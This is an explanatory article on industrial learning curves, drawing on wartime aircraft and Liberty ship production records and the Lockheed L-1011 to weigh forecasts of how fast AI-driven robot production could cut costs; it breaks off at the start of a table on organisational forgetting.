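# Forecasting AI-driven acceleration of industrial production from historical learning curves

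## What a learning curve is

A learning curve describes how the cost of a product, or the labour needed to make it, falls as its makers produce more of it. Engineers developed the idea in aircraft factories between the world wars, and planners, economists and business strategists then applied it to many other industries. Forecasters have recently used evidence from past industries to explore how fast output could grow and costs could fall if AI can do much of the work of running and staffing factories.

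Robots are the usual test case. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd starts from a robot that costs about $100,000 and an output of perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that costs will fall 20% with every doubling of production, as they did for solar power, and concludes that a thousandfold increase in production would bring the cost down to about $10,000. The starting cost, the percentage and the number of doublings each need a closer look.

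### Wright's aircraft

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft maker. In 1922 he began studying how cost varied with quantity, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), a US Air Force officer's thesis. He published the results in February 1936 as *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes his graphs, which plotted cost, or one component of it, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. The line dropped steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it became roughly straight. Wright had little data, with a sequence of fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

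Wright named several causes. Workers got better with practice and were disrupted by fewer changes. The time spent setting up machines and fixtures was spread over more units, and better tooling and standard procedures let less skilled workers do the job. Mishina points out that this closely matches Adam Smith's 1776 account of the pin factory, where dexterity, time saved between tasks and machinery explained why ten workers could make 48,000 pins a day. But Smith was writing about the benefits of large-scale production, which are different from learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, groups Wright's explanations into three and finds that only one is unambiguously a case of an organisation learning. Thompson adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

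The idea was not wholly new in 1936, as Thompson dates its use in military procurement and scheduling to at least a decade earlier. *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting* (Billon, 1960) reports that by 1960 the Air Force was using the curve to negotiate prices, judge contractors' efficiency and estimate how much a plant could produce in a mobilisation. Hours might therefore have fallen along the curve because people had planned for them to. To check this, Billon collected labour records for 54 products from three manufacturers that did not plan with such a curve. In most cases the hours still fell in a regular pattern.

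### The formula

Wright's law is the claim that the straight line holds as a rule. In symbols,

C = a·X^(-b)

where X is cumulative output (all the units made so far), C is the cost of unit number X, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is an exponent that sets how steeply cost falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log C = log a − b·log X, which is a straight line with slope −b. The form has one obvious merit. As Michel Baudin, in *Learning or experience curves* (2011), observes, a straight falling line on ordinary graph paper would eventually arrive at negative costs.

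Exponents are hard to judge by eye, so most people quote the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(-b) at any point on the curve, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(-b), and b = −log₂(1 − learning rate). Engineers usually name the curve by the percentage of the cost that remains after a doubling, so a higher percentage means slower learning. A 90% curve has a learning rate of 10%, while an 80% curve has a learning rate of 20% and b = 0.322. Because that makes the exponent −b about −1/3, RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* also calls the 80% curve the "Minus One-third Curve".

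On an 80% curve, if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs $10.70, or 0.8^10 = 10.7% of the first, which is Todd's tenfold reduction.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes more units than the last. The first took one extra unit and the tenth took 512, and each cut the unit cost by 20%. In dollars, the first doubling cut it by $20 and the tenth by $2.70. A plant with steady monthly output will therefore see its costs fall quickly at first and then hardly at all, even though each doubling still cuts them by the same percentage. Doublings come at regular intervals only if output keeps growing.

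A good deal hangs on the learning rate. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of measured rates lie between 5% and 40%. The arithmetic across that range runs as follows:

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost left after ten doublings | Growth in cumulative output needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 59.9% | about 11,700-fold |
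| 10% | 0.152 | 34.9% | 96-fold |
| 20% | 0.322 | 10.7% | 8.6-fold |
| 30% | 0.515 | 2.8% | 3.8-fold |
| 40% | 0.737 | 0.6% | 2.6-fold |

Todd gives the same range and takes 20% as a reasonable middle. His $100,000 robot would come down to about $60,000 at the low end of the range and about $600 at the high end. Some products have little or no learning curve. Way and colleagues note that minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no significant long-run decline.

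A learning curve can track either the average cost of all units so far, called the cumulative average, or the cost of each unit. Wright's curve, as Colasuonno describes it, tracked the cumulative average labour cost of airplanes. J. R. Crawford, working with data from the Second World War, fitted the same formula to the hours for each unit. On an 80% curve of Wright's kind, the latest unit costs only about 68% of the average (the factor is 1 − b after the first few units), so treating the average as the current cost overstates the current cost by nearly half.

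A learning curve also depends on where the count of units starts. The Stanford Research Institute proposed replacing X with B + X, where B is the maker's experience from similar products, counted in equivalent units. With B = 10 and the same exponent, unit 1,024 costs 23% of unit 1 instead of 10.7%, because the maker began partway down the curve. This matters for robots, since a firm that already builds cars or industrial arms has some relevant experience. But B is hard to measure, and Colasuonno cites a report that the institute gave up its formula for that reason.

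### What goes on each axis

The formula has only two variables, and people put different things under both names.

The most common mistake in reading the vertical axis is to treat labour hours as cost. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each, counting hands-on work by Boeing and its subcontractors. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of 89%. The price that the government paid fell by 40%, from $242,200 for the first aircraft of the main production version to $144,824 for the last. Boeing had improved the bomber, so the fall in price somewhat understates the gain. But materials make up most of an airplane's total cost, and faster work does not by itself make them cheaper.

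Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, asked whether the straight line was an accurate description. One of his arguments, as Colasuonno retells it, is that a total can follow a straight line on logarithmic scales only if all its parts fall at the same rate. But the parts fall at different rates. Colasuonno reports a 1952 study that found an average curve of 75.4% for assembly work and 87.1% for machining. The part that falls most slowly makes up a growing share of the total, which slows the overall decline. If assembly and machining take equal hours on the first unit, machining accounts for 81% of the hours per unit after ten doublings, and the combined learning rate has dropped from about 19% to about 15%.

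In the extreme case, one part of the cost has no downward trend. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) splits the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its components. The cost of building plants fell from 1902 to 1970, much as expected of a technology, then rose for two decades. The price of coal fluctuated without a trend. McNerney and colleagues argue that even if construction costs started falling again, the price of coal would set a floor under the cost of electricity.

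Price differs from cost because it includes the seller's margin. Thompson quotes the Boston Consulting Group, which built its business in the 1960s and 1970s on what it called the experience curve, as claiming that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling, "without limit". The evidence was weaker than the claim, partly because it drew on prices. Michel Baudin objects that the firm's classic text, Bruce Henderson's *Perspectives on Experience* (1972), presents prices, and the firm's own history, *The Experience Curve*, traces the concept to growth rates and price declines in semiconductors. Price and cost may move together over decades of hard competition, but they can diverge over a few years. If a maker's cost falls from $80 to $64 while a new rival forces its price down from $100 to $70, the price falls by 30% but the cost by only 20%.

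For AI, the most important confusion about learning curves is whether the horizontal axis shows cumulative output or the rate of output. Cumulative output counts every unit so far, whereas the rate is units per month or per year. A higher rate brings economies of scale, such as larger machines and a finer division of labour, which would cut costs even if nobody learned anything. Wright labelled his axis simply N, and Mishina suspects he was indifferent between the two measures. Both rise together in a growing factory, so their effects can rarely be separated statistically. When Boeing wound down B-17 production, the rate fell while cumulative output kept rising. The 100 bombers of December 1944 took 21,357 hours each, well above the August figure.

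Todd's forecast applies a learning rate to the increase in annual production rather than in cumulative production. This makes little difference when output grows steadily for years, because both quantities then double at the same pace, but it matters in a sudden expansion. Suppose makers have built 10,000 robots in total, and new factories then suddenly raise output from 10,000 a year to 10 million a year. Annual production has risen a thousandfold, but after one month cumulative production has risen only about 84-fold, or 6.4 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, a robot then costs about $24,000. The cost gets near $10,000 only after a year at the new rate.

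A learning curve also depends on whose output is counted. Wright counted the airplanes in a single production sequence, while the solar figure that Todd borrows counts the panels of an entire industry. The choice depends on spillover, the learning that passes from one plant, firm or country to another. If ten equal firms are on an 80% curve and all learning spills over, each has the costs of a firm that made the industry's whole output. If none spills over, each has a tenth of the experience and costs 2.1 times as high. BCG's consultants described something like the second case when they explained that a client kept cutting its costs but only just survived because it was following larger competitors down the same curve.

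Billon found that learning curve slopes varied by more than six percentage points within every category of production he examined, including among models of one basic product from one firm. Small differences in slope compound, so after ten doublings an 80% curve leaves 11% of the original cost and an 86% curve leaves 22%.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Cost may also fall for reasons unconnected with how much anyone produces. Research goes on in laboratories, materials improve, and ideas arrive from other industries. The simplest rule of this kind takes its name from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Read as a rule about cost, Moore's law is a steady percentage fall per year:

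C(t) = C(0)·(1 − m)^t

where t is the number of years and m the yearly fall. Output does not appear in it.

Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative output, and a rule in which cost falls steadily with time can produce identical data. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from What's New Under the Sun, gives an example in which the cost of solar panels falls 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production. Each price cut doubles demand, so cumulative output also doubles every two years, and plotting cost against cumulative output gives a perfect 80% curve even though experience contributed nothing. More generally, if cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, so that X = X(0)·e^(gt), Wright's law becomes C = C(0)·e^(-bgt), which is a steady fall with time at the rate b·g. Cost data therefore can't distinguish the two rules when output grows at a constant rate, as it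 roughly does in most markets.

AI could break the pattern by making production grow much faster. If an industry used AI to fit twenty years of such growth, or ten doublings of cumulative output, into two years, its unit cost would fall to about 11% of the starting level under Wright's law but only to 80% under Moore's law, in which cost depends on elapsed time rather than units made.

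## What made aircraft cheaper to build

Production records cannot be used to separate the effects of experience, scale and time while output grows steadily. They are more informative when output drops, as it did for Boeing's B-17 bomber near the end of the Second World War and Lockheed's L-1011 airliner in the 1970s. In both cases, the labour needed per aircraft rose again.

### Inside Boeing's plant

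Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle delivered five B-17s of the main production version in September 1941 and 362 in March 1944. Boeing then began converting the plant to the larger B-29, and B-17 output fell. Labour per airframe had fallen 89% by August 1944 but was rising again by December. Mishina fitted Wright's law to the 40 months to December 1944 and got an exponent of 0.472, or a learning rate of 27.9%. The fitted curve accounts for about 92% of the variation in labour hours on a logarithmic scale. But its errors follow a pattern, with a long run of misses through 1944, which suggests that it leaves out something important.

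Mishina went through the plant's records and found that new machinery, a simpler design and a more skilled workforce did not explain the fall in labor hours per bomber. Boeing had planned the plant for 75 bombers a month and had made 96% of its wartime investment there by the end of 1942, yet hours kept falling for another year and a half. Boeing's engineers made more than 1,500 changes to the bomber, mostly because combat crews kept finding weaknesses, and many of the changes added guns. The workforce became less skilled as experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors and the number of women, most of them new to factory work, rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944.

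Aircraft began to move through the building faster. Assembly took about 80% of direct labour hours, and workers spent much of that time reworking parts that did not fit. Templates, clearer procedures and better tools made the parts more uniform. Boeing also split the bomber into more, smaller subassemblies so that more people could work on one airframe without getting in each other's way. The average time an airframe spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. At 350 bombers a month, that meant about 170 unfinished aircraft on the floor instead of nearly 520, in a building that was already short of space.

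This left little slack, so a late part could hold up everything after it. The staff who planned and controlled production grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though some of the later group worked on the B-29. Mishina concludes that it was these managers who learned, by finding out how to keep parts and work flowing, so that workers spent less of their day waiting, fetching and correcting mistakes.

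### Three measures of experience

If managers learned by coping with higher output, the number of bombers built may be the wrong measure of experience. Mishina compared it with two other measures, the months elapsed and the plant's highest monthly output to date. Each of his regressions also included the current rate of output and capital per hour of labour.

He needed data from the cutback to run this test. While output is rising, the current rate is usually also the record, and over the first 31 months the two had a correlation of 0.996. During the cutback, the current rate fell while the record stayed at 362 a month. Time and cumulative output kept rising as the plant became less efficient.

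Elapsed time, cumulative output and record output each explained between 97% and 98% of the variation in hours, so fit alone could not distinguish them. The regressions using elapsed time or cumulative output underestimated hours whenever hours stopped falling. Using record output removed most of that pattern, although the formal test for a remaining pattern was inconclusive. When Mishina put cumulative output and record output into the same regression, the exponent on cumulative output shrank to 0.05, which was not statistically different from zero, while the exponent on record output was 0.44.

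His preferred equation, leaving out the small effect of capital, is roughly

hours per airframe ∝ X^(-0.27) · Z^(-0.52)

where X is the current monthly output and Z is the highest monthly output so far. The gain from X is reversible, because a plant loses it when production slows. The gain from Z stays. Between August and December 1944 output fell from about 260 bombers a month to 100, which by this equation raises hours by 29%. The actual rise was 39%.

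Wright's law and Mishina's equation give very different forecasts for a plant that has stopped growing. Suppose a plant has built 7,000 bombers and holds output at 350 a month. Its cumulative output doubles in 20 months, and Wright's law predicts that hours per bomber will fall by another 27.9%. Mishina's equation predicts no fall, because the plant is only repeating what it can already do.

Mishina acknowledges that the main weakness of his model is that it rests on one study of one plant. He also grants that the confusion of converting to the B-29 may have hidden some learning during the cutback. In a comment published with Mishina's chapter, the economist Ross Thomson raises a harder problem, which is that managers who learn to run a plant better will raise its output and cut its hours at the same time. Record output may therefore be as much a result of learning as a cause of it. Thomson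 also doubts that one explanation covers the whole period. Labour productivity grew by about 14% a month until mid-1942, while new equipment was still arriving, and by about 4% a month afterwards. He credits much of the early gain to the equipment and to mass-production methods that Boeing probably learned from other firms.

### The German bomber programme

German records support the view that the gains came from changes in production methods more than from workers' experience. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) uses annual audits of seven aircraft makers, most of which built the Junkers Ju 88 bomber or parts of it. Across three of the firms, average hours per Ju 88 fell from 100,000 in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. Junkers needed only about 7,000 by 1943. Yet new recruits made up around 40% of its workforce in every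 year from 1939 to 1942, and between 19% and 37% left each year. Few people stayed long enough for practice to explain gains of that size. The auditors credited assembly lines, better methods and interchangeable parts. At Siebel, one of the smaller firms, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one bomber dropped from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943.

Managers also need a reason to cut costs. Until 1937 the German air ministry paid aircraft makers their costs plus a percentage, so a firm earned more by spending more. The ministry then switched to fixed prices for series production, which let a firm keep part of its savings, and periodically reset those prices using the firm's latest costs. Budraß and colleagues think that Junkers may have held back some improvements until just after a price cut. If so, the cost curve partly reflects when it was most profitable to introduce improvements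 the firm already knew how to make.

Learning also explains less of the growth in German aircraft output than the fall in hours might suggest. After 1941, output rose mainly because the firms kept adding workers and machines and used their capacity more fully. Value added per blue-collar worker in these firms grew by 17.3% a year in 1938 and 1939 but by only about 3.5% a year in 1942 and 1943. These figures use current prices, which were falling, so they understate the gains somewhat. The slowdown is at odds with the sudden leap in efficiency that historians often credit to Albert Speer, who became armament minister in February 1942.

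### From hours to cost

A learning rate of 27.9% greatly overstates how quickly bombers got cheaper. The price the US government paid for a B-17 fell by only 40% between the first and last aircraft of the production version. Boeing built 6,847 of that version, or about 12.7 doublings of cumulative output, so a constant learning rate of about 4% accounts for the whole fall. Over ten doublings, a 27.9% rate would reduce the price to 3.8% of its starting level, while a 4% rate would reduce it to 66%. The 4% estimate is crude because it rests on two contract prices. It is probably too low, because the last bombers were better than the first, but no reasonable correction would raise it to 27.9%.

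The Junkers accounts show where the money went. Between 1940/41 and 1942/43 the cost of a Ju 88 fell by a third, from 196,825 to 131,145 Reichsmarks:

| Part of the cost | 1940/41 | 1942/43 | Fall | Share of the total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 141,996 | 101,500 | 29% | 62% |
| Direct labour | 14,998 | 5,750 | 62% | 14% |
| Everything else | 39,831 | 23,895 | 40% | 24% |

Direct labour was less than 8% of the cost of the Junkers bomber at the start, so eliminating it entirely would have cut the cost by less than 8%. Some of the labour saving was also unrelated to learning, because the firms increasingly used foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates, who cost them less than German workers.

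Materials got cheaper too, which a forecast based on labour hours would leave out. Experienced workers spoil fewer parts, and suppliers have learning curves of their own.

### Why Lockheed's airliner got harder to build

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. The plane competed fiercely with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and airlines' orders rose and fell with the economy, so Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the direct labour hours for each of 238 L-1011s, excluding work on major parts made by subcontractors, such as the wings.

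The hours Lockheed needed to build each aircraft fell to 226,000 for number 112, about a sixth of what the first had taken. They then rose to a second peak at number 181, which was finished in March 1980. A standard learning curve fitted to the first 112 aircraft gives a learning rate of 30%. Fitted to all 238, it gives 18% and leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained.

A strike in late 1977 probably doesn't explain the peak in hours per aircraft, because output was already very low at the time and the peak came more than two years later. Lockheed might also have kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, but that probably doesn't explain the peak either, since it came when output had recovered, not when it was lowest.

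Benkard explains the rise by organisational forgetting, the loss of production know-how over time. The standard curve treats experience as a running total that never shrinks. His model lets part of it fade every month:

E(t) = δ·E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E is the firm's stock of experience, q is the number of aircraft built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Hours per aircraft fall as a power of E. Benkard estimates δ at 0.96, so about 61% of experience survives a year (0.96^12). Hours fall by about 36% for each doubling of E. This is steeper than the standard curve gives because some of the learning replaces what the firm has lost.

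The model also accounts for changes to the product. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage, on the same line as the older versions. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other. The first -500 therefore took about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the old type would have. Building the two in equal numbers would keep hours on both about 11% higher than building the same total of one version. Including forgetting and incomplete spillover reduces the unexplained variation from 45% to about 7%.

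Lockheed's labour hours per aircraft rose because it built few aircraft during the slump and lost experience, then introduced a version to which only part of the remaining experience applied. Its labour contract probably made matters worse. Under the union's seniority rules, workers could move up into a vacancy or displace junior colleagues during layoffs, and one opening could shift as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard had no records of hiring and turnover, so his estimate that 39% of experience was lost each year combines the effects of people leaving, changing jobs and getting rusty at tasks they rarely repeated.

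Under this equation, a plant running at a steady rate stops gaining experience when each month's output only replaces what the plant has lost, which happens at E = q/(1 − δ), or 25 months' worth of production. After that, hours per aircraft stay flat unless the firm builds faster. In Benkard's simulations for Lockheed, building a single version at 20 a year takes an average of 373,700 hours per aircraft, and building the same total number at 40 a year takes 324,600, or 13% less.

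Both studies therefore predict that learning stalls when output stops growing, but they disagree about why. Benkard, drawing partly on conversations with people in the industry, thinks workers hold most of the experience, while Mishina thinks managers do. Forgetting at Lockheed's rate cannot explain the 39% rise in hours per plane at Boeing's Seattle plant between August and December 1944. Even if Boeing had built nothing in those four months, forgetting would have cut its experience by about 15% and raised hours by 11%. Boeing seems mostly to have lost the advantages of a high production rate, though Benkard found little sign that the production rate had a separate effect at Lockheed.

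German firms also lost productivity when they changed products, some much more than others. When the Ju 88 makers moved to a new version of the bomber in spring 1941, labor hours rose for a few months and then returned to the old trend by June. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg had to switch from complete bombers to wings for the Ju 88, then to a new heavy bomber and finally to a fighter. Its value added per worker fell while the other firms' generally rose. The plant also came to depend on concentration camp prisoners, who made up 53% of its manual workforce by March 1944, so the product changes may not fully explain the decline.

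Forgetting also affects competition. In the theoretical model of *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010), firms can both gain and lose experience. An industry may end up with a moderate leader or one dominant firm, and the same starting conditions can lead to more than one outcome.

### Passing know-how to a second plant

A rapid expansion needs new plants, and workers at a new plant do not automatically have the knowledge gained at the old one. The US government ran something close to a test of this during the war, when it had several companies build the same bombers. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone, 2022) compared nine of the second plants with the plant that had started each programme. It measured the learning loss, which is the share of the first plant's gains that was missing when the second plant built its first aircraft.

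| Bomber and first plant | Second plant | Learning loss | Best hours per pound, second plant | Best hours per pound, first plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17, Boeing Seattle | Douglas, Long Beach | 12% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | Lockheed-Vega, Burbank | 2% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| B-24, Consolidated San Diego | Consolidated, Fort Worth | 3% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| | Ford, Willow Run | 106% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| | Douglas, Tulsa | 47% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
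| | North American, Dallas | 54% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| B-29, Boeing Wichita | Bell, Marietta | 49% | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| | Boeing, Renton | 14% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| | Martin, Omaha | 36% | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The average loss was 36% of the first plant's cost reduction, which sets a second plant back a long way. On an 80% learning curve, unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, so a first plant that has built 1,024 units has cut its cost by 89.3%, to 10.7% of the original. A second plant that misses 36% of that reduction starts at about 43% of the original cost. That is four times the first plant's current cost, and the level the first plant reached after only 14 units.

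How the companies handled the transfer explains much of the spread. For the B-17, Boeing, Douglas and Vega set up a joint committee to share drawings, schedules and improvements with one another, and Douglas and Vega both eventually beat Boeing's lowest labor hours. The B-24 had no such committee. Consolidated staffed its Fort Worth plant with managers and engineers from San Diego, but North American's Dallas plant depended on drawings from Ford that were so poor that North American redid them.

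Ford lost the benefit of Consolidated's experience because it chose to start again. Its production chief thought Consolidated built bombers the way a tailor makes suits, and Ford designed the Willow Run plant in Michigan around car-industry methods. It had to redo 30,000 drawings, and it scrapped nearly half of the 21,000 jigs and fixtures it had built. Its early aircraft took more labour than San Diego's first ones had. By March 1944 the plant was making more than 400 bombers a month, and it eventually needed by far the fewest labour hours per aircraft of any B-24 plant. Mishina notes that these improvements came so late that the war ended before the plant reached full capacity. The method that is cheapest in the long run may therefore be the wrong choice for a country that needs aircraft quickly.

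Eight of the nine second plants eventually matched the first plant's hours at the same point in cumulative output, but only three beat its best figure. All nine had long runs, from about 500 aircraft to more than 8,000. Johnstone thinks a plant building only 50 or 100 aircraft would probably never have caught up. In his six modern cases, all aircraft components from the past 30 years, the loss ranged from 23% to 56% and averaged 38%, very close to the wartime figure. He works for Lockheed Martin and the modern data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check them.

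### Predicting later aircraft from early ones

Forecasters usually have data only on the first aircraft built. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, faced this problem in the late 1940s while estimating the cost of alternative weapons. He finished *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (Alchian, 1963) in 1949, but it was not published for 14 years because the data were secret. He analysed wartime records for 22 cases of airframe production and found that the learning rate varied between types of aircraft and that the curves did not predict labour hours reliably. Benkard suspects that forgetting explains some of this variation. If firms forget, aircraft built at different speeds will appear to have different learning rates even when the underlying process is the same.

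The L-1011 shows that a learning curve that fits well can still predict badly. The curve for the first 112 aircraft predicts about 190,000 hours for number 181 and 165,000 for number 238, but Lockheed never got below 226,000. An analyst looking at the first five years of production would have seen a close fit and a normal-looking learning rate, with no sign that hours would later rise.

Orders for the L-1011 were unusually erratic, but labour hours can be hard to forecast even for a steadier programme. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, quotes a 2008 study by Fox and colleagues on the most favourable case, in which one plant builds an almost identical product in large batches with no breaks or design changes. They warn that even then, projections "do not necessarily yield reliable forecasts of labor hours."

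## What made wartime ships faster to build

Aircraft makers kept changing their designs, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in labour came from practice and how much from building a different product. The Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War, seemed to avoid this problem because many yards built the same design within a few years. Economists came to treat it as the clearest recorded case of learning.

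The Liberty ship programme began in 1941, when the US Maritime Commission set out to expand the merchant fleet. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) reports that 16 yards delivered 2,580 of these standard ships in four years, by far the longest production run of any ship design.

Shipbuilders traditionally assembled a hull on the berth from which they launched it. The Liberty yards did much of this work away from the berths, where workers welded steel plates into large sections that cranes then lifted onto the hull. After the launch, crews finished the ship at a nearby dock, and the yard usually laid another keel on the empty berth within a day. A yard's output depended mainly on how many berths it had and how long each ship occupied one, so faster building raised capacity even without new berths. Yards also had fewer unfinished ships at any one time and needed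 less dock space to finish them. A yard that delivers ten ships a month has about 90 in progress if each takes 273 days, and 16 if each takes 48.

Those were the building times of the first and last Liberty ships at the California Shipbuilding Corporation's yard in Los Angeles, or Calship. The other three of the four largest yards had similar gains:

| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Fewest hours | Labour hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Fewest days | Days, last ship |
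|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 | 406,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 31 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 302,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 25 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 412,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 28 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 294,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 20 | 25 |

The table leaves out a ship that Richmond built in seven days as a publicity stunt.

Calship's labour hours fell by 73% between its first Liberty ship and its last, but the cost to the Commission fell by only 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. Calship built 336 Liberty ships, or about 8.4 doublings of cumulative output, so labour hours fell by an average of about 14% per doubling and cost by about 4%. The B-17's price also fell by about 4% per doubling.

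All four yards spent more hours on their last Liberty ship than on their best one. The increase was 13% to 17% at three yards and 80% at Oregon. Calship set its record in June 1943, around the time it also began building tankers, and later switched to the heavier, more complex Victory cargo ship. Such changes may explain part of the increase.

### Rapping's estimate

The economist Leonard Rapping published the classic study of the programme, *Learning and World War II Production Functions*, in 1965. Labour hours per Liberty ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122%. Rapping called this about 40% a year, which is a simple average. The compound rate is 30%, still far above the 2.4% a year he gives for the whole American economy between 1909 and 1961. He expected learning to stand out in these yards because almost everyone was new to shipbuilding,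 including the managers, who had succeeded in other industries.

Rapping fitted an equation to pooled data from 15 yards:

y = A·e^(λt)·W^α·L^β·Y^γ

Here y is a yard's monthly deliveries in tons, W is the number of ways in use, L is hours worked, Y is the yard's cumulative output and t is time. A is a constant, λ measures the time trend and γ measures learning. The yards joined the programme on different dates, so in any month some had built many more ships than others. This helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

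With each doubling of cumulative output, a yard could produce 11% to 34% more from the same labour and slipways. The exponent on cumulative output, γ, averaged 0.23 across six regressions, or 17% more output per doubling. If output rises in proportion to labour, that is equivalent to 15% fewer hours per ship. The time trend had no significant effect. An earlier study by Searle (1945) examined yards individually and found that hours per ship fell by 12% to 24% with each doubling.

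Robert Lucas, a leading theorist of economic growth, wrote in 1993 that the Liberty ships were "the best evidence I know of that bears on on-the-job productivity change". Rapping, however, urged extreme caution in interpreting his own regressions, and Thompson says later writers rarely heeded this warning.

### Cranes, welding and cracked hulls

Rapping had no figures for capital, so he used the number of shipways as a proxy. But a yard's number of shipways hardly changed, while its other equipment did. If a yard adds cranes as it builds ships, its cumulative output and its stock of cranes rise together, and a regression that omits the cranes will attribute their effect to cumulative output.

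Thompson found the missing figures on yard equipment in the US National Archives. Equipment per berth varied widely among the yards. Four yards with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per berth, while three with below-average productivity had 27. The more productive yards also had 60% more floor space for prefabrication. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, one of the less productive yards, had the most machinery per berth of the seven.

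The change in investment at Calship over time matters more for the learning estimate. In early 1941 the Commission approved $9.1 million for 14 ways and their supporting facilities, a third of what it eventually approved for the yard. It added $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment in January 1942, after Calship had laid 19 keels. In June, after 50 keels, it approved $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment, which let workers assemble bigger sections before lifting them. Further approvals added $8.2 million by January 1943. By then, approved investment had grown 2.4-fold, excluding later spending to convert the yard to Victory ships.

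That growth is too small to explain the whole gain. Even if 1% more capital raised output by 0.5%, a generous assumption, 2.4 times the capital with the same workforce would raise output per hour by only 55%. Calship's output per hour rose 3.7-fold between its first ship and its last. Thompson also points to how little of the yard existed at the start. Construction began in January 1941, and workers laid the first keel in May, when much of the yard was still a building site. The first crews therefore had much less equipment than the approved sums suggest, and they often used different methods from later crews. Thompson estimates that low productivity on the first dozen or so ships may explain half of the wartime productivity growth.

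A slow start like this can badly mislead a forecaster because it makes the whole learning curve look steeper than it is. If half of the hours on Calship's first ship were due to the unfinished yard, the learning rate between the first and last ships would be 7% instead of 14%.

The extra equipment may itself have been a product of learning, since managers might have needed experience to know which cranes to ask for. Thompson replies that the main investments followed unexpected increases in the size of the programme. For example, Calship won a contract for another 109 ships on January 16, 1942, and the Commission approved the new prefabrication buildings the same day. But he also quotes the Commission's vice-chairman, Vice Admiral Vickery, who told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". If Vickery was right, at least some of the investment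 depended on what people had learned by building ships.

Yards also gained some of their speed by lowering quality. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour. Yards paid bonuses for fast work and supervised it poorly, and more than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Thompson found that ships built more productively were more likely to fracture. A learning curve measured in hours per ship doesn't account for weld quality, so time saved by careless welding appears as progress.

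Thompson then attributed a large majority of Calship's productivity growth to capital, and most of the rest to changes in quality, employment and the use of capacity. This left almost nothing for learning, compared with the 12% to 24% per doubling in Searle's study. But the result comes from one yard and assumes that investment was independent of experience. Thompson's later work on wartime shipbuilding still finds a role for learning. There is strong evidence that Rapping's figure is too high, but weaker evidence that the true figure is zero.

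### How quickly the yards forgot

Economists have also argued over how long the yards kept what they learned. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple replaced Rapping's running total with a stock of experience that fades each month, as Benkard later did for Lockheed's airliner. The scholar César Hidalgo, quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, says they estimated the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, only about 3% of a yard's know-how survives a year.

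The new estimates in Thompson (2007), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, are much lower and "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts them at 3% to 6% a month. The difference matters greatly for a yard that stops work. If it is on an 80% curve and halts for a year, the estimates imply the following:

| Know-how lost per month | Whose estimate | Know-how left after a year | Hours on the next ship, relative to the last |
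|---|---|---|---|
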